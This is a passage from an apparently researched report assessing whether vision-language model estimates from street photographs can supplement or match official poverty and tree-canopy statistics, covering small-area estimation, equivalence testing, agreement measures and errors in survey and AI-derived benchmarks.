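| 9 points | 0.64 | 35.7% | 7.2 points |
| 16 points | 0.36 | 32.3% | 9.6 points |

The photographs help a little where the survey is fairly good and a lot where it is weak. Where there is no survey estimate, γ is zero and the city has only the prediction, which has an error of 12 points.

*Spatial Fay-Herriot Models for Small Area Estimation with Functional Covariates* (2013) suggested satellite imagery as a predictor, and *Releasing survey microdata with exact cluster locations and additional privacy safeguards* (2022) used features from satellite images as predictors. A VLM's estimate from street photographs could enter the equation in the same way.

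It would also bring its own noise, because an image estimate based on ten usable photographs is less reliable than one based on forty. Markwitz, Moretti and Salvatore (2026), in *A Spatial Fay-Herriot Model*, warn that ignoring such noise can make the combined estimate worse than the survey alone. In the first invented area, suppose a shortage of photographs adds 20 points of noise to the prediction. If the city keeps the survey's weight at 0.64, the error of the combined estimate is 10.2 points, compared with 9 for the survey alone. If it counts the noise as part of the model error, the survey's weight rises to 0.87 and the combined error falls to 8.4 points. The city therefore needs to know how noisy each image estimate is, which is often unknown.

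Photographs also have to outperform cheaper predictors. In *Scalable Joint Modeling of Dependent Multi-Type Survey Data for Small Area Estimation*, Kong, Parker and Holan (2026) treated ACS income and poverty figures for South Dakota census tracts as the truth and added realistic sampling noise to them. Modelling income and poverty together instead of separately cut the mean squared error by about 10% for income and 12% for poverty. The models used only the share of White residents and information from neighbouring tracts. An image estimate is worth buying if it improves on a model like this. Tan's results on floor counts suggest that it would do so mainly where existing records are sparse.

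The Fay-Herriot model offers weaker protection against model error than prediction-powered inference. Random sampling protects a citywide average from any kind of model error, but an estimate for one area depends on that area being reasonably typical. If a landlord has repainted a street of poor households, the prediction will be too low and will lower the combined estimate. The stated error of 7.2 points is typical across many areas and may be much too small for this one.

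### What statistical offices require

Statistical offices publish some model-based figures, such as the US Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates. So using a model doesn't in itself rule out an image estimate for official use, but the office has to know and report how large the errors are. Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, for example, offices should measure and document sampling and other errors, and keep figures comparable over time and between regions. A VLM's raw answer comes with no measure of error, but the methods in this section can supply one.

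A common test for releasing a figure is its coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the estimate. Markwitz and colleagues use a limit of 16.5%. In guidelines for several of its surveys, Statistics Canada has asked users to treat figures with a coefficient above 16.5% with caution and not to publish those with one above 33.3%. Under these guidelines, adding the image estimates would move the second invented area from unpublishable (16/40, or 40%) to publishable with caution (9.6/32.3, or 30%). The first area would improve only from 22.5% to 20% and would still need caution. A citywide average of 15% would pass with or without photographs, because the survey alone has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is 8% of the average.

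Statistical offices have been cautious about images for some time. Lu and colleagues quote a United Nations task team on satellite data, which wrote in 2017 that moving from counting to estimating from sensors would require "convincing, statistically sound results". In Britain, the Data Science Campus of the Office for National Statistics has used Street View images and a segmentation network to estimate roadside vegetation in Cardiff and Newport. That was a research project on something visible from the road, which is very different from producing an official poverty figure.

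### A random sample from the same place and period

All of this depends on a random sample of true values from the population the city wants to describe. If the sample isn't random, the correction fails, and improving the VLM won't necessarily fix it. Song and colleagues showed this with American house prices. They made homes in the top fifth of prices ten times as likely as the rest to have a known price, then estimated how price relates to income, night-time lights and road length. Every version of prediction-powered inference gave biased results, and so did the analysis that used only the known prices.

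Household surveys face this problem when people don't respond. If poor households respond less often for unrecorded reasons, the surveyed rates will be too low, and using them to correct the image estimates will carry the bias into the citywide figure. The city can adjust for non-response that depends on recorded characteristics, such as district or type of housing. But comparing respondents with non-respondents on those characteristics can't rule out unrecorded causes.

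Correcting VLM estimates with old survey data, as a city might do to save money, carries a similar risk. Suppose a VLM overestimated poverty by 5 points in the year of the last survey and overestimates it by 8 points now, because the city has stopped repairing its streets. Subtracting 5 points leaves the new average 3 points too high. The 95% interval, at about 1.6 points either side, would exclude the true value without showing that anything was wrong. A correction measured in Phoenix and applied in Boston could fail in the same way. A city could detect either error only by collecting new true values.

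*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) proposes a way to correct poverty estimates from satellite images without collecting new ground truth data. If such methods work, they would remove the main cost of the combined approach. But the correction then has to assume something about how the errors behave, and a city would need a sample to check that assumption.

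A different problem arises when the model has been trained on the same sample used for the correction. In another test, Song and colleagues trained a model partly on the sample's true values. In the worst cases, intervals that should have contained the true coefficient 90% of the time did so only about half the time, because the model's errors were unusually small in the sample. Song and colleagues consider this a serious threat because companies rarely disclose what their VLMs were trained on.

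For a city, the threat from official figures in the training data seems manageable. If a VLM has seen old figures for all areas alike, a random sample still measures its errors fairly, and answers from a new survey can't be in an older model's training data. A more likely mistake is adjusting the prompt until the VLM's estimates match the survey answers, then using those same answers to measure its error. Zhu and Gligorić avoided this by using one set of human labels to choose the setup and another to correct its results.

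A city might also try to save money by surveying mostly the areas where the VLM is unsure. This is valid as long as every area has a known chance of selection and the analysis weights the results accordingly. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) tested the idea on text, using GPT-4o's stated confidence in its answers. The model was often overconfident, so some items had a very small chance of selection and a very large weight when they were drawn, and the confidence intervals were often wide.

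The method requires an image estimate for every area in the average, so areas without usable photographs need separate treatment. A city that dropped them, as the Phoenix researchers did, would get a valid average only for its photographed areas and would have to survey the others directly.

How much a city gains also depends on the survey it already has. In American cities, the ACS covers nearly every tract but has too few interviews in each, so the Fay-Herriot model suits them better. Prediction-powered inference is more useful to a city that can afford to survey only 100 of its 1,145 areas, if it has recent photographs of the rest.

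## Whether a non-significant difference shows that two measures agree

Howell and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o replicates official poverty data because the redlining effect did not differ significantly between the two sources. They call this an equivalence test, but its null hypothesis was that the effects are equal. A non-significant result can mean that the difference is small, or that the data are too noisy to reveal a large one.

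### Why weak studies pass most easily

Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it. *The replication of equivalence studies* (2022) notes that an apparent null result may reflect a small sample, and that the same effect could be significant in a larger one.

The canopy results from Phoenix show that the outcome of the test can depend on sample size. In the stacked regression with ZIP-code baselines, GPT-4o's redlining effect differs from the official one by 0.35 SD, with a standard error of 0.16. That is about 2.2 standard errors, so the difference is significant. With half as many redlined block groups, the standard error would have been about 0.23. The same difference would then have been only 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant, and GPT-4o would have passed.

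For poverty, the difference is −0.11 SD, with a standard error of 0.13 in the ZIP-code version and 0.12 in the spatial-lag version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, uses the rule that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. For Phoenix, that is a difference of 0.36 SD in the ZIP-code version and 0.34 SD in the spatial-lag version. The official effect in the spatial-lag version is 0.58, so if GPT-4o had captured only half of it, the test would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing the difference.

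The grading study also shows why the estimate alone isn't enough. One comparison of 33 cases found a non-significant difference of −0.08 SD (95% interval −0.49 to 0.33). Another, of 55 cases, found a significant difference of 0.21 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37). The first estimate is closer to zero, but its interval includes larger differences than the second's does. The study treats the first result as inconclusive.

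### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the example of checking that a new variety of potato contains nearly the same concentration of some molecule as an existing one. The researchers first choose a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. If d is the true difference, the hypotheses are

- null hypothesis: d ≤ −Δ or d ≥ Δ
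- alternative: −Δ < d < Δ.

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which statisticians credit to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. One test tries to reject d ≤ −Δ, and the other tries to reject d ≥ Δ. At the 5% level, both of these must hold:

(estimate + Δ) / standard error > 1.645

(estimate − Δ) / standard error < −1.645

Running two tests doesn't raise the error rate above 5%, because d can't be both below −Δ and above Δ, so at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true.

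The two conditions amount to a simple rule about a confidence interval, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) sets out. Researchers can declare equivalence if the interval

estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. This is a 90% interval, because each one-sided test leaves 5% at its own end. A noisy study has a wide interval and so tends to fail, whereas in an ordinary significance test noise makes it easier to pass.

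### Choosing the margin from the decision

In Phoenix, the SD of benchmark poverty is about 22 percentage points, so a margin of 0.15 SD is about 3.3 points. Whether an error of that size matters depends on how a city would use the result.

Suppose earlier research suggests that redlining raised poverty by about 14 points, and a city will fund repairs in redlined areas if the effect is at least 5 points. Image estimates could understate the effect by up to 9 points without changing the decision, so a reasonable margin is 9 points, or 0.41 SD. Suppose instead that a state pays the city $1 million for every point of the effect and can accept an error of $2 million. The margin is then 2 points, or 0.09 SD. The same image estimates could be equivalent to the survey for the first decision but not for the second.

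*What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) says that justifying a margin is one of the hardest parts of the method, and warns that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too large. Researchers normally set the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards they could choose one wide enough to pass. Some statisticians are trying to relax this requirement. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops a version of the two one-sided tests based on e-values, an alternative to p-values as a measure of evidence.

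### The Phoenix poverty effects

Howell and colleagues' main estimates of the effect of redlining on poverty were 0.64 SD with ACS data (95% interval 0.56 to 0.72) and 0.58 SD with GPT-4o (0.50 to 0.64). As an illustration, treat these as independent. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are about 0.041 and 0.036. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.041² + 0.036²) = 0.054,

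and the 90% interval for the difference of −0.06 runs from about −0.15 to 0.03. GPT-4o would fail at a margin of 0.10 and barely pass at 0.15.

The two estimates aren't independent, because both come from the same block groups. If a bootstrap draw includes the poorest redlined areas, both effects will tend to rise, so their difference will vary less than it would if the estimates were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, for example, the standard error would be about 0.039 and the interval would run from −0.12 to 0.00, which still extends beyond an equivalence margin of 0.10.

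The study's own estimate of the difference, from the stacked regression with ZIP-code baselines, gives a much less favourable result. With a difference of −0.11 and a standard error of 0.13, the 90% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.10. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) recommends repeating an equivalence test over a range of margins, which gives these p-values:

| Margin (SD) | Illustration (−0.06, standard error 0.054) | Published difference (−0.11, standard error 0.13) |
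|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 0.15 | 0.048 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | below 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.35 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

An equivalence test requires a p-value below 0.05, so the published difference passes the test only if the margin is set at about 0.32 or more. That margin would be good enough for the city deciding whether to fund repairs, but far too wide for the state paying by the point.

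The team's sustainability index is canopy minus poverty, with both in SDs. In the spatial-lag version, the official redlining effect on this index is −0.45. The effect estimated with GPT-4o is 0.24 closer to zero, which makes it a little under half the size of the official one, and the difference is significant.

### What 27 redlined areas can establish

The illustration uses published intervals that look too narrow for a sample with 27 redlined block groups. Benchmark poverty in these areas has an SD of 23 points, about the same as in the whole sample. Before any controls, the standard error of their average poverty is therefore about 1/√27, or 0.19 SD. To reduce the standard error to 0.041, the controls and spatial terms would have to account for about 95% of the variation among redlined areas. The demographic controls account for 56% of the variation across the whole sample.

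The interaction's standard error of 0.13 is more plausible. If GPT-4o's estimates correlate with the benchmark as strongly within redlined areas as they do across the sample, the gap between the two standardised values has an SD of about 0.67 in those areas. The mean gap over 27 areas then has a standard error of about 0.13.

With a standard error of 0.13, the 90% interval extends 0.21 SD on either side of the estimate. The Phoenix comparison therefore could not have shown equivalence at a margin of 0.15 or 0.20 SD, even if the two estimated effects had been identical. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, a study needs a margin of about 2.93 standard errors, which is 0.38 SD in Phoenix.

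A margin of 0.15 would need a standard error of about 0.051. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of redlined areas, that would take

27 × (0.13 / 0.051)² ≈ 175 redlined areas,

or more if neighbouring areas have similar errors. Phoenix doesn't have that many, so researchers would have to pool several cities. Pooling would also show whether GPT-4o's errors differ between cities, which no number of block groups in Phoenix could.

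Pre-registering a margin would have made the team consider sample size before collecting any images. They could have calculated that 27 areas were too few for a narrow margin, and then added cities or accepted a weaker claim. They would also have had to specify in advance which regression to use for the comparison. The difference between GPT-4o's effect and the official one is −0.11 SD in the stacked regressions but +0.33 SD in the separate spatial-lag regression against the ideal group. A researcher who chose the regression after seeing these results could report either close agreement or a large gap.

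A margin calculated from the results is still useful as a limit on how large the difference could be. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such limits "exclusion bounds". For poverty in Phoenix, the results exclude a difference of more than about 0.32 SD, but they do not establish whether a difference of that size matters.

The journal version appeared in 2026, and Howell describes it as "a proof of concept" in *Research Sponsors*, a page on the lead author's website. AntJam-Howell's repository for it lists no equivalence margin among the main analyses. Because the data are public, other researchers could run a proper equivalence test fairly easily. They could reuse the study's bootstrap, calculate the difference between the two redlining effects in each draw, and check whether the middle 90% of the differences lies inside a chosen margin. Taking the difference within each draw accounts for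 the pairing of the two measures.

No published study of street-view images or VLMs appears to have run an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. Most report a correlation or a rate of agreement. In *Interpretable Multimodal Framework for Human-Centered Street Assessment* (2025), for example, experts reviewed 90 images of communities in Harbin, China, and agreed with the model's scores 84% of the time. The paper includes no minimum rate for acceptable agreement. The experts judged whether the model's scores were reasonable instead of scoring the images themselves, which probably made agreement more likely.

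Small samples are a problem in this literature too. When Tan replaced the photographs used to estimate house prices, Gemini gave valid answers both before and after for only 10 of the 120 tracts. Tan marks that result separately. A non-significant change across 10 tracts would be very weak evidence that Gemini had ignored the photographs.

### Equal gaps with wrong values

Even a study that passed an equivalence test with a narrow margin would show only that the average gap between two groups is about the same in both sources. The model's estimates for individual areas could still be badly wrong.

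This example reuses the four invented areas, A to D, with benchmark poverty rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An old policy affected C and D. The first set of image estimates below is the one used earlier. In the second set, the VLM gets the right average for the affected areas and for the unaffected areas, but reverses the order of the two areas within each group.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
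| Estimates for A, B, C and D | 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% | 20%, 10%, 40%, 30% |
| Standardised effect (benchmark 1.79) | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Gap between groups (benchmark 20 points) | 10 points | 20 points |
| Correlation with benchmark | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Limits of agreement | +1.5 to +23.5 points | −19.6 to +19.6 points |
| Concordance coefficient | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Calibration slope | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Both sets reproduce the standardised effect exactly. But the first is too high everywhere, and a city using the second to find its poorest area would choose C instead of D.

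In the second set, errors of +10 and −10 points cancel within each group, but they may not cancel in another city. Suppose a VLM overestimates poverty by 10 points where buildings are old brick and underestimates it by 10 where owners have recently repainted. If redlined areas are half old brick and half repainted, the average error is zero. In a city where they are 80% old brick and 20% repainted, it is +6 points.

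The last three rows of the table are standard ways to find errors that a comparison of group effects misses.

**Limits of agreement.** Bland and Altman, who popularised this method in medicine in the 1980s, proposed looking at the difference between two measurements of the same thing. The limits are

average difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences.

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between these limits. The limits are in the original units, so a city can judge whether errors of that size are acceptable. Bland and Altman also recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements, which shows whether errors grow as the values rise.

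**The concordance coefficient.** Lin's coefficient, from 1989, measures how closely the pairs of values fall on the line where estimate and benchmark are equal:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of estimates + variance of benchmark + (difference in means)²)

The concordance correlation coefficient equals 1 only if every estimate equals its benchmark. Scatter lowers it, as in an ordinary correlation, but so do estimates with the wrong average or the wrong spread. A low value doesn't show which of these is responsible. The coefficient also tends to be higher in a city with a wider range of poverty rates, even if the typical error is the same.

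The **calibration slope** is the slope of a regression of the benchmark on the estimates. If it is 1, a 10-point difference between two estimates corresponds on average to a 10-point difference in the benchmark. A slope above 1 means the estimates understate differences on average, and a slope below 1 means they exaggerate them. The slope doesn't detect a constant error in level, which appears in the intercept, and it can equal 1 even when individual errors are large.

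### The same checks in Phoenix

The published averages, spreads and R² are enough to approximate all three for GPT-4o's poverty estimates. The limits of agreement run from about 54 points below the benchmark to 11 points above it, and the concordance coefficient is about 0.28, although the correlation is 0.77. A single pair of limits also doesn't show how much the error differs between groups. On average, the estimates are too low by 9 points in the ideal group, 23 in the stable/declining group and 42 in the redlined group. If the benchmark uses a broader definition of poverty than the prompt did, that explains part of the gap, but a city would still need to correct for it.

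Howell and colleagues' regression of ACS poverty on GPT-4o's estimates supplies the calibration line:

ACS poverty = 10.2 + 2.2 × GPT-4o's estimate,

in percentage points. Using this line to convert the group averages gives:

| Group | GPT-4o | Converted | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4% | 19% | 13% |
| Stable/declining | 11% | 34% | 34% |
| Redlined | 20% | 54% | 62% |

The conversion gets the middle group right but makes the ideal group look too poor and the redlined group not poor enough. The gap between those two is 35 points after conversion, compared with 48 in the benchmark. Some shortfall is normal, because regression predictions are always pulled towards the average when the fit is imperfect. But a city that needed the gap in percentage points would still underestimate it by more than a quarter.

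### What standardising hides

The same estimates look much better in SDs because standardising rescales them by a larger factor. The calibration line multiplies differences between GPT-4o's estimates by 2.2, while standardising both series in effect multiplies them by about 2.8 (the slope divided by the correlation). This gives the estimates the same spread as the benchmark, whether they vary because of real differences in poverty or because of noise. Multiplying by 2.8 widens the 16-point gap to about 45 points, close to the official 48.

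That is reasonable for comparing patterns, but standardised estimates show only that one area is, say, two SDs poorer than another. Converting that gap to percentage points requires the benchmark's SD, which someone without official data wouldn't have. Standardising each year separately would also remove any citywide change. If poverty rose by 5 percentage points in every block group, the standardised values would stay the same.

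It also hides how coarse the original answers were. GPT-4o had to choose a band 20 points wide before giving a number, and its average estimate across the sample was about 10%. Any answer outside the lowest band had to be at least 20%, so at least about half of its answers must have been in the lowest band. Even for the redlined areas, GPT-4o's average is on the border between the two lowest bands, while the benchmark average is in the second highest.

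Averaging over 17 images and five runs gives block groups a smooth range of values, but it's unclear how much the exact numbers add beyond the band they fall in. Researchers could test this by replacing each of GPT-4o's answers in *Multimodal LLM, Geospatial AI, and Urban Policy* with the midpoint of its band and recalculating the R², which was 0.60. If the R² hardly changed, GPT-4o would in practice be sorting photographs into a few broad classes, and the apparent precision would come from averaging.

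## How much error the official benchmark contains

GPT-4o's poverty estimates for Phoenix leave 40% of the variation in the American Community Survey (ACS) estimates unexplained. Part of that gap is GPT-4o's error, and part is sampling error in the ACS. The more of the gap that comes from sampling error, the more the comparison understates GPT-4o's accuracy.

### Sampling error in one block group

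The ACS starts with about 3.5 million addresses a year, according to *Bayesian Hierarchical Models For Multi-type Survey Data* (2022), and ends with roughly 2 million interviews. Over five years that is about 7% of American homes, or around 42 interviews in a block group with 600 homes. If the true poverty rate there is 30%, and the interviews are a simple random sample of households, the standard error is

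√(0.30 × 0.70 / 42) = 7 percentage points.

The Census Bureau publishes margins of error at 90% confidence, which are 1.645 standard errors, or about 12 points here. A survey figure of 30% therefore has a confidence interval of 18% to 42%. For a tract made up of three such block groups, the margin is about 7 points. Published margins are usually somewhat wider than these because the ACS gives households unequal weights.

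Margins of error can be very large for less common characteristics. *Harnessing the Potential of the American Community Survey* (2016) reports that the ACS estimated that about 60 people carpooled to work in one census tract in Carter County, Tennessee, with a margin of 48, so the true number could easily be 12 or 108. *A Bayesian Spatial Berkson error approach* (2023) cites earlier work which found that ACS margins are on average 75% larger than those of the 2000 census long form, the detailed questionnaire that the ACS replaced.

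Small samples also produce false zeros. If 5% of households in a block group are poor, 42 interviews will include none of them about 12% of the time, and the official rate will be 0%. An image estimate of 5% would then be correct but count as an error. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) describes the same problem with population counts. In most states, the ACS finds no American Indian or Alaska Native residents in most block groups, but the sample may have missed some who live there.

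A survey can be accurate overall but inaccurate for small groups. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) simulated a 1% survey of Nebraska that sampled each racial group in proportion to its size. The error for the whole population was well within the target, but errors were larger for Native, Black and Asian residents than for White residents.

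The Census Bureau advises users of small-area figures to check the margin of error and to combine neighbouring areas if it is too wide. Averaging the figures for two equally large block groups, each with a standard error of 7 points, gives a standard error of about 5 points.

### The highest R² a perfect estimate could reach

Suppose true poverty rates across a city have an SD of 10 points, and the survey adds an independent error of 6 points to each. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the survey figures is

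10² + 6² = 136.

Of the total variance of 136 in the survey's estimates, only 100 is real variation in poverty, so the survey's reliability is 100/136, or 0.74. Even a VLM that gave the true rate for every area would have an R² of only 0.74 against the survey, because no photograph shows which households the survey happened to pick.

Dividing an observed R² by the reliability gives the R² that the same estimates would have against error-free figures. An observed R² of 0.60 becomes

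0.60 / (100/136) = 0.82.

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. The true SD is unknown, but researchers can estimate it by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the survey figures and taking the square root.

For Phoenix, where benchmark poverty has an SD of about 22 points, the correction depends on how noisy the ACS figures are:

| Typical standard error | Margin of error | Reliability | Corrected R² |
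|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 points | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 7 points | 12 points | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 9 points | 15 points | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 11 points | 18 points | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 14 points | 23 points | 0.60 | 1.01 |

If the survey's error is roughly 7 points, correcting for it makes a modest difference. GPT-4o's rescaled estimates typically differed from the benchmark by 14 points, and removing the survey's error leaves about √(14² − 7²), or 12 points, which is still too large for grant decisions. The correction also raises the 95% interval that Howell and colleagues report for the R² from 0.54 to 0.65 to about 0.60 to 0.72.

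This calculation also helps with the puzzle of why GPT-4o's standardised redlining effect without controls (2.16) was no smaller than the ACS one (2.05). If noise in the ACS is the whole explanation, and both sources are equal to true poverty plus independent noise, then

- the two reliabilities multiplied together equal the R² between the sources, 0.60
- GPT-4o's reliability divided by the ACS's equals (2.16/2.05)², or 1.11.

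The ACS's reliability would then have to be √(0.60/1.11), or about 0.74, which would require a typical standard error of 11 points. That is well above the rough estimate of 7, though unequal weights could explain some of the difference. Survey noise therefore probably explains only part of the match, and GPT-4o probably also overrates poverty in redlined areas relative to affluent ones. Other researchers could replace the estimate of 7 points with the actual margins of error by running the code in AntJam-Howell's repository.

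### When the correction misleads

Standard errors differ between areas, and using their average makes the survey look more reliable than it is. If half the areas have a standard error of 2 points and half have 10, the average standard error is 6, which gives an error variance of 36, but the average of the squared standard errors is 52. If the true values have a variance of 100 across areas, the ceiling on R² is therefore 100/152, or 0.66, rather than 0.74.

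The correction also assumes that the survey's errors are unrelated to the errors in the image estimates. This fails if a VLM has memorised the ACS release used to test it, or if someone has fitted a model to that release. The estimates can then reproduce the survey's sampling errors, so their R² can exceed the ceiling, and dividing by the reliability would raise it further. A corrected R² above 1, as in the last row of the table, can result from shared errors, standard errors that are too high, or chance in a small sample.

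Sampling errors shared by the predictors and the poverty rate probably affected one of the Phoenix comparisons. Demographic variables from the ACS predicted poverty almost as well as GPT-4o did, but they come from the same interviews as the poverty rate. If the survey happened to interview too many graduates in a block group, its share of graduates will be too high and its poverty rate will probably be too low, so the share of graduates partly predicts the error in the poverty rate. GPT-4o's estimates from photographs don't have this advantage, so they may outperform the demographic variables by more than the published figures suggest.

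Even a valid correction accounts only for random error. It doesn't show whether the estimates are 20 points too low everywhere, or whether the survey measures the wrong thing.

### Noise in a comparison of two groups

Suppose poverty is 20 points higher in redlined areas than elsewhere, and true rates within each group have an SD of 10 points. A survey error of 6 points changes the results in two ways:

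| | True rates | Survey figures |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 20 points | 20 points |
| SD within each group | 10 points | 11.7 points |
| Standard error of the average of 27 areas | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Standardised effect | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The difference in percentage points is still right on average, but its confidence interval is about 17% wider. A study would need 37 redlined areas instead of 27 to recover the original precision. The standardised effect shrinks because its denominator includes the noise.

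Two standardised effects can therefore match because their sources are about equally noisy, and one can look too small just because its source is noisier. Analysts can avoid this by comparing effects in percentage points, provided both sources measure the same thing.

### Different years and different definitions of poverty

*A Bayesian hierarchical small-area population model* (2021) notes that the Census Bureau recommends labelling a five-year ACS figure by its last year. A "2023" figure is therefore an average of 2019 to 2023. In a neighbourhood where poverty fell from 40% to 20% over those years in equal steps, the ACS figure is 30%. A VLM that correctly estimated 20% from photographs taken in 2023 would appear to be 10 points too low. Neighbourhoods change at different speeds, so the size of this gap varies, which lowers R², most of all in gentrifying areas. If poverty had fallen by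 the same amount everywhere, the gap would affect only the level of the estimates.

The Phoenix benchmark may have a larger problem with its definition of poverty, since its average of 34% for the stable/declining group looks too high for a rate based on the federal poverty line. The repository takes its canopy data from Tree Equity Score, a mapping tool by the nonprofit American Forests that shows where US cities most need trees. According to Tree Equity Score's *Methods & Data*, the tool also measures poverty, as the share of people below 200% of the federal poverty line. Its other variables include the dependency ratio and linguistic isolation, which resemble controls in the Phoenix regressions.

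The team may have used Tree Equity Score's poverty variable, which would explain the 34%. This is only an inference, since the preprint describes the benchmark as the share below the poverty line itself. Comparing the repository's data with the published ACS tables could quickly test it.

If the inference is right, the benchmark makes GPT-4o look less accurate than it is. GPT-4o's average estimate for the stable/declining group was 23 points below the benchmark, but only about 4 points below the city's poverty rate of around 15%. The age of the data would also matter more, because Tree Equity Score uses ACS responses from 2017 to 2021, while the photographs date from 2023.

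### Trees from the street and from above

The canopy comparison has a mismatch that better data wouldn't remove. *Quantifying Urban Canopy Cover with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) points out that overhead images can't represent canopy as people see it from the street. The Green View Index measures that separately, as the average share of a street-level image that trees fill. A back garden full of trees raises the overhead figure but may add nothing to the index.

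GPT-4o's prompt asked for something close to the Green View Index, and the segmentation network measured almost the same thing by counting pixels. These are the averages next to the overhead benchmark:

| Group | Benchmark (from above) | GPT-4o (from the street) | Segmentation (from the street) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 14.7% | 4.3% | 12.9% |
| Stable/declining | 12.1% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Redlined | 7.4% | 2.5% | 10.0% |

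The gap between GPT-4o's canopy estimates and the segmentation results is better evidence of error by GPT-4o than its gap with the benchmark, because segmentation used the same photographs. Unless segmentation counted about three times as many tree pixels as the photographs contain, GPT-4o underestimated canopy even by the definition in its prompt.

GPT-4o captured the contrast between neighbourhoods better than segmentation did. Redlined areas have 50% as much canopy as ideal ones in the benchmark, 58% in GPT-4o's estimates and 78% in the segmentation results. Segmentation's averages are closer to the benchmark, but this is probably a coincidence arising from how the two define canopy.

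### A canopy benchmark made by another model

The canopy benchmark is itself the output of an AI model. Google's *An Introduction to Environmental Insights Explorer* (2024) says the model was trained to sort the pixels of overhead images into types such as "tree" and "road". An area's canopy figure is its percentage of "tree" pixels, and Google calls its figures "modeled estimates". *Creating new tree shade with the power of AI and aerial imagery* (Lombardo and Alcantara, 2020) describes an early version for Los Angeles. Planes took colour and near-infrared photographs between spring and autumn, software compared images from different angles to build a height map, and a tree-detection model then scanned the images.

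The repository's reference to Tree Equity Score probably doesn't mean that the team changed its canopy data. In *Ushering in the Next Generation*, Washington interviewed the head of the team behind the tool, who described its canopy data as "AI-derived" and said they came from Google's Environmental Insights Explorer.

The R² of 0.40 for canopy therefore measures how well two AI models agree, one using street photographs and the other, Google's, using aerial photographs. Aerial photographs are better suited to measuring canopy, but Google's guide gives no error rate. Even small errors would matter, because benchmark canopy in the Phoenix block groups has an SD of only about 4.4 points. If Google's figures are typically off by 2 points at random, their reliability is about 0.79 and the corrected R² is 0.50. If they are off by 3 points, the reliability is 0.54 and the corrected R² is 0.74.

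A machine-learning model also produced London's official canopy map, but the Greater London Authority tested the map in *Tree Canopy & Green Cover Mapping* (2024). People labelled 4,000 random points by eye, and the map was right at about 93% of them. Canopy covers 19.6% of London on this map, so a map with no trees would have been right at about 80%. If the mistakes were split evenly between missed trees and false ones, nearly a fifth of the mapped canopy would not be canopy. Many of these errors would cancel out in the total for London, but fewer would in a single neighbourhood.

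The model often missed young trees and trees without leaves, and 87% of its image tiles were from April 2022. It also usually counted vegetation taller than 4 metres, including large shrubs, as canopy. The GLA acknowledges that there is no universal definition of canopy.

Estimates of Chicago's tree cover vary widely with the method and definition used. *Estimating Chicago's tree cover and canopy height using multi-spectral satellite imagery* (2022) reports 4.8% from airborne laser measurements in 2017, but nearly 16% from a 2020 tree census that included shrubs. A VLM estimate of 10% would be about twice the first figure and well below the second. Whether the benchmark counts shrubs also matters in a desert city like Phoenix, where the prompt told GPT-4o to count large ones.

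### Labels that are too coarse or contain the answer

*CityLens* uses one house price per ZIP code, which is too coarse to be a good benchmark for census tracts. Tan found that 68% of the sampled tracts had the same value as at least one of their five nearest neighbours. For 46% of tracts, the median value of those five neighbours equalled the tract's own value.

Suppose a ZIP code contains three tracts where homes really cost $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000, and the benchmark puts all three at $400,000. A VLM that estimated every price correctly would have an MAE of about $67,000, while a method that copied the benchmark value from a neighbouring tract in the same ZIP code would have an MAE of zero. The benchmark therefore penalises estimates that detect real differences within a ZIP code, and Tan concludes that the comparison can't show whether the images capture those differences.

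The floor counts in OpenFACADES, a public dataset of building images, have a different fault because a commercial VLM was given each building's floor count from OpenStreetMap along with the photograph it was labelling. Tan compared these labels with estimates from the images alone. For buildings of 16 or more floors, only 47% of the image-only estimates fell in the right height band, compared with 97% of the released labels.

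The released labels matched OpenStreetMap for 79% of buildings with one or two floors, and for a higher share of tall buildings. A model that relied on the photograph should do worse on tall buildings, because their rooflines are often out of frame. The pattern strongly suggests that the labelling model copied the number it had been given, and some of the released captions name OpenStreetMap as the source.

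Testing a new VLM against these labels partly measures whether it agrees with OpenStreetMap. A VLM that also gets the OpenStreetMap value in its prompt could score very well without using the photograph. Tan avoided this problem by using a separate set of floor counts in the same dataset, which came directly from OpenStreetMap. Those counts exclude floors inside the roof, which can look like an extra storey in a photograph, so Tan accepted answers within one floor.

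### Deprivation in London

An official figure can also be precise and up to date but leave out part of what people want to know. England's Index of Multiple Deprivation influences where public money goes, and Trust for London's *Deprivation deep dive (5)* calls it the most complete local picture of poverty available. But the charity argues that the index underestimates deprivation in London.

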